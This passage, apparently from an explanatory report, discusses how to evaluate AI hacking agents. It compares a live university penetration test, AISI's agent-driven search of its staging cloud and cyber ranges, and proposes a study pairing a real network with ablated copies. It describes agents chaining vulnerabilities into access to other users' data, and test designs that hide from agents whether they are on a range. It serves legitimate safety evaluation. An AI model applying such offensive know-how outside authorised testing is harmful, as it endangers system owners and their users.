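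Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep working but adds no security knowledge. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours, a weakness that short tasks hardly reveal. This supports AISI's decision to move from such tasks to whole networks. It does not show that a range would have predicted the live results better, because the study did not include one. Each agent had only one run on the network, so some of the difference between their results may be chance.

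Eight of the ten professionals found a web page that let them control Windows computers remotely, but ARTEMIS missed it because it struggled with graphical interfaces. The professionals gave up on an old server whose web page modern browsers would not load, while ARTEMIS got in from the command line. A range designer might easily leave out graphical tools and outdated machines, and a range without them would have hidden both differences.

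The models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, so second place is weak evidence of what agents can do now. Participants also earned points for each separate weakness, so the ranking doesn't measure whether an agent can connect weaknesses into an attack chain, as an intruder must.

### AISI's search of its own cloud

AISI tested newer models on the staging copy of its research platform mentioned earlier, where engineers try out changes. No researcher depended on this copy and it held no real data, but the live platform had the same weaknesses. AISI tried three methods over two weeks.

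Reading the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical". An experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than the model reported, or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate choices, and others were already handled by other parts of the system. Checking the reports took so long that this method required the most staff time.

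The other two methods were letting an agent explore the system on its own and having a security researcher approve each of the agent's actions. Both found the five-step route, mentioned earlier, to other researchers' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens, so staff time was probably the main cost.

This is good evidence that agents can chain weaknesses nobody planted, in a system built for real use. AISI notes that the skills resemble those its ranges test. But it didn't publish scores for each model, so readers can't check whether the models that did best on its ranges also did best on its cloud.

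### Why a live test is a weak anchor on its own

One network can't represent all networks. The university's machines mostly ran Unix-like systems, and a test at a company that relies on Windows might have produced a different ranking. The total number of weaknesses in the network is also unknown, so evaluators can compare how many each participant found but not what share of the total that was. The ten professionals found 49 between them, and most of those were found by only one or two people each, so there were probably many more.

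A live test also needs the owner's permission, which comes with conditions. The university ruled out phishing, locking people out of their accounts and anything that might interrupt its services, though real intruders do all of these. Owners who agree may be unusually confident in their security.

Nobody can repeat the university test on a new agent under identical conditions, because staff rightly fixed every reported weakness before Lin and colleagues published.

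The university's IT team also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that it would normally have blocked, which made the network more like a range without defenders in that respect. Participants had about ten hours for work that usually takes one or two weeks.

According to Le, there is limited evidence that results on a test network carry over to working systems, because designers seldom make claims about fidelity that anyone could prove wrong. "Our range is realistic" is too vague to test. A better claim would be "an agent that completes this range in half its attempts will reach the customer database in about half its attempts at a company like this".

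### A study that pairs a real network with its copies

Researchers could test that claim by running the same agents on a real network and on several ranges that copy it. The most complete range would include everything the researchers could reproduce, including a defender and simulated employees, and each of the others would leave out one feature. Lin and colleagues already plan to build working copies of their test environment. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same exercises with and without defenders, but had no real network for comparison.

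The table lists what should happen if the earlier design rule is right, and only features that affect the attacker need to be realistic.

| Range | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Complete copy | Same success rate as the real network |
| No logos or artwork | No change |
| No decoy hosts | More successes |
| No old documents or false leads | More successes |
| No Windows protection for stored logins | More successes |
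| No defender | More successes |
| No simulated employees | Fewer successes, because the defender notices the agent more easily |

The researchers would copy the network just before the live test, so that the copies would still have its weaknesses after the owner fixed the real network. They would have to undo each agent's changes before the next attempt. Many owners would refuse to leave a serious vulnerability open until the last attempt, so a staging system like AISI's may be the best place to start.

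Agents would need the same budget, starting account and instructions in the range and on the real network. The instruction "You are authorised to test the systems on this list" would be true in both settings and would not reveal which one the agent was in. The network's owner could warn security staff that a test would take place within three months without giving the date, and one manager could have the power to stop the test.

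The researchers would also run the agents on an ordinary training exercise of similar size. If the agents ranked in the same order and had similar success rates there as on the real network, the range operators would be right, and companies could use the exercises they already have. The builders of measurement ranges would be right if results on the complete copy matched those on the real network, results on the training exercise did not, and removing the features in the table changed the results as expected.

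An exercise might rank agents correctly but overstate each one's success rate by 20 percentage points. It would then help a company choose an agent, but not judge how much danger the company was in. Exercises can also be too hard. Tung and colleagues ran two agents, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5, three times each on the office part of the CIDeX network. One never broke into a machine, and the other never got beyond the first machine it broke into.

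If the complete copy failed to match the real network, neither side would be right. The difference would have to come from something missing from the copy, such as real employees, and the researchers would need to find it before trusting any of the ranges.

Removing one feature at a time can also miss the combined effects of features. Decoy hosts may matter little on their own but a great deal when a defender is watching for scans, so a few ranges should lack two features at once.

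To reliably detect a change from 50% to 70%, the researchers would need about 93 attempts on each range, or 651 across the seven in the table. The better version of ARTEMIS cost $59 an hour, so at ten hours per attempt, the total would be about $384,000 for each agent.

The live network would allow far fewer attempts than the range. If an agent succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be 27% to 73%, so even a poor range might seem to match. Testing several agents would help, because a range whose results were unrelated to those on the live network would rank five agents correctly by chance only once in 120 times. The live results would still have to differ enough between agents to establish the correct ranking. The researchers would then have to repeat the study on other kinds of networks, because a range that predicts results at a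 university may not do so at a bank.
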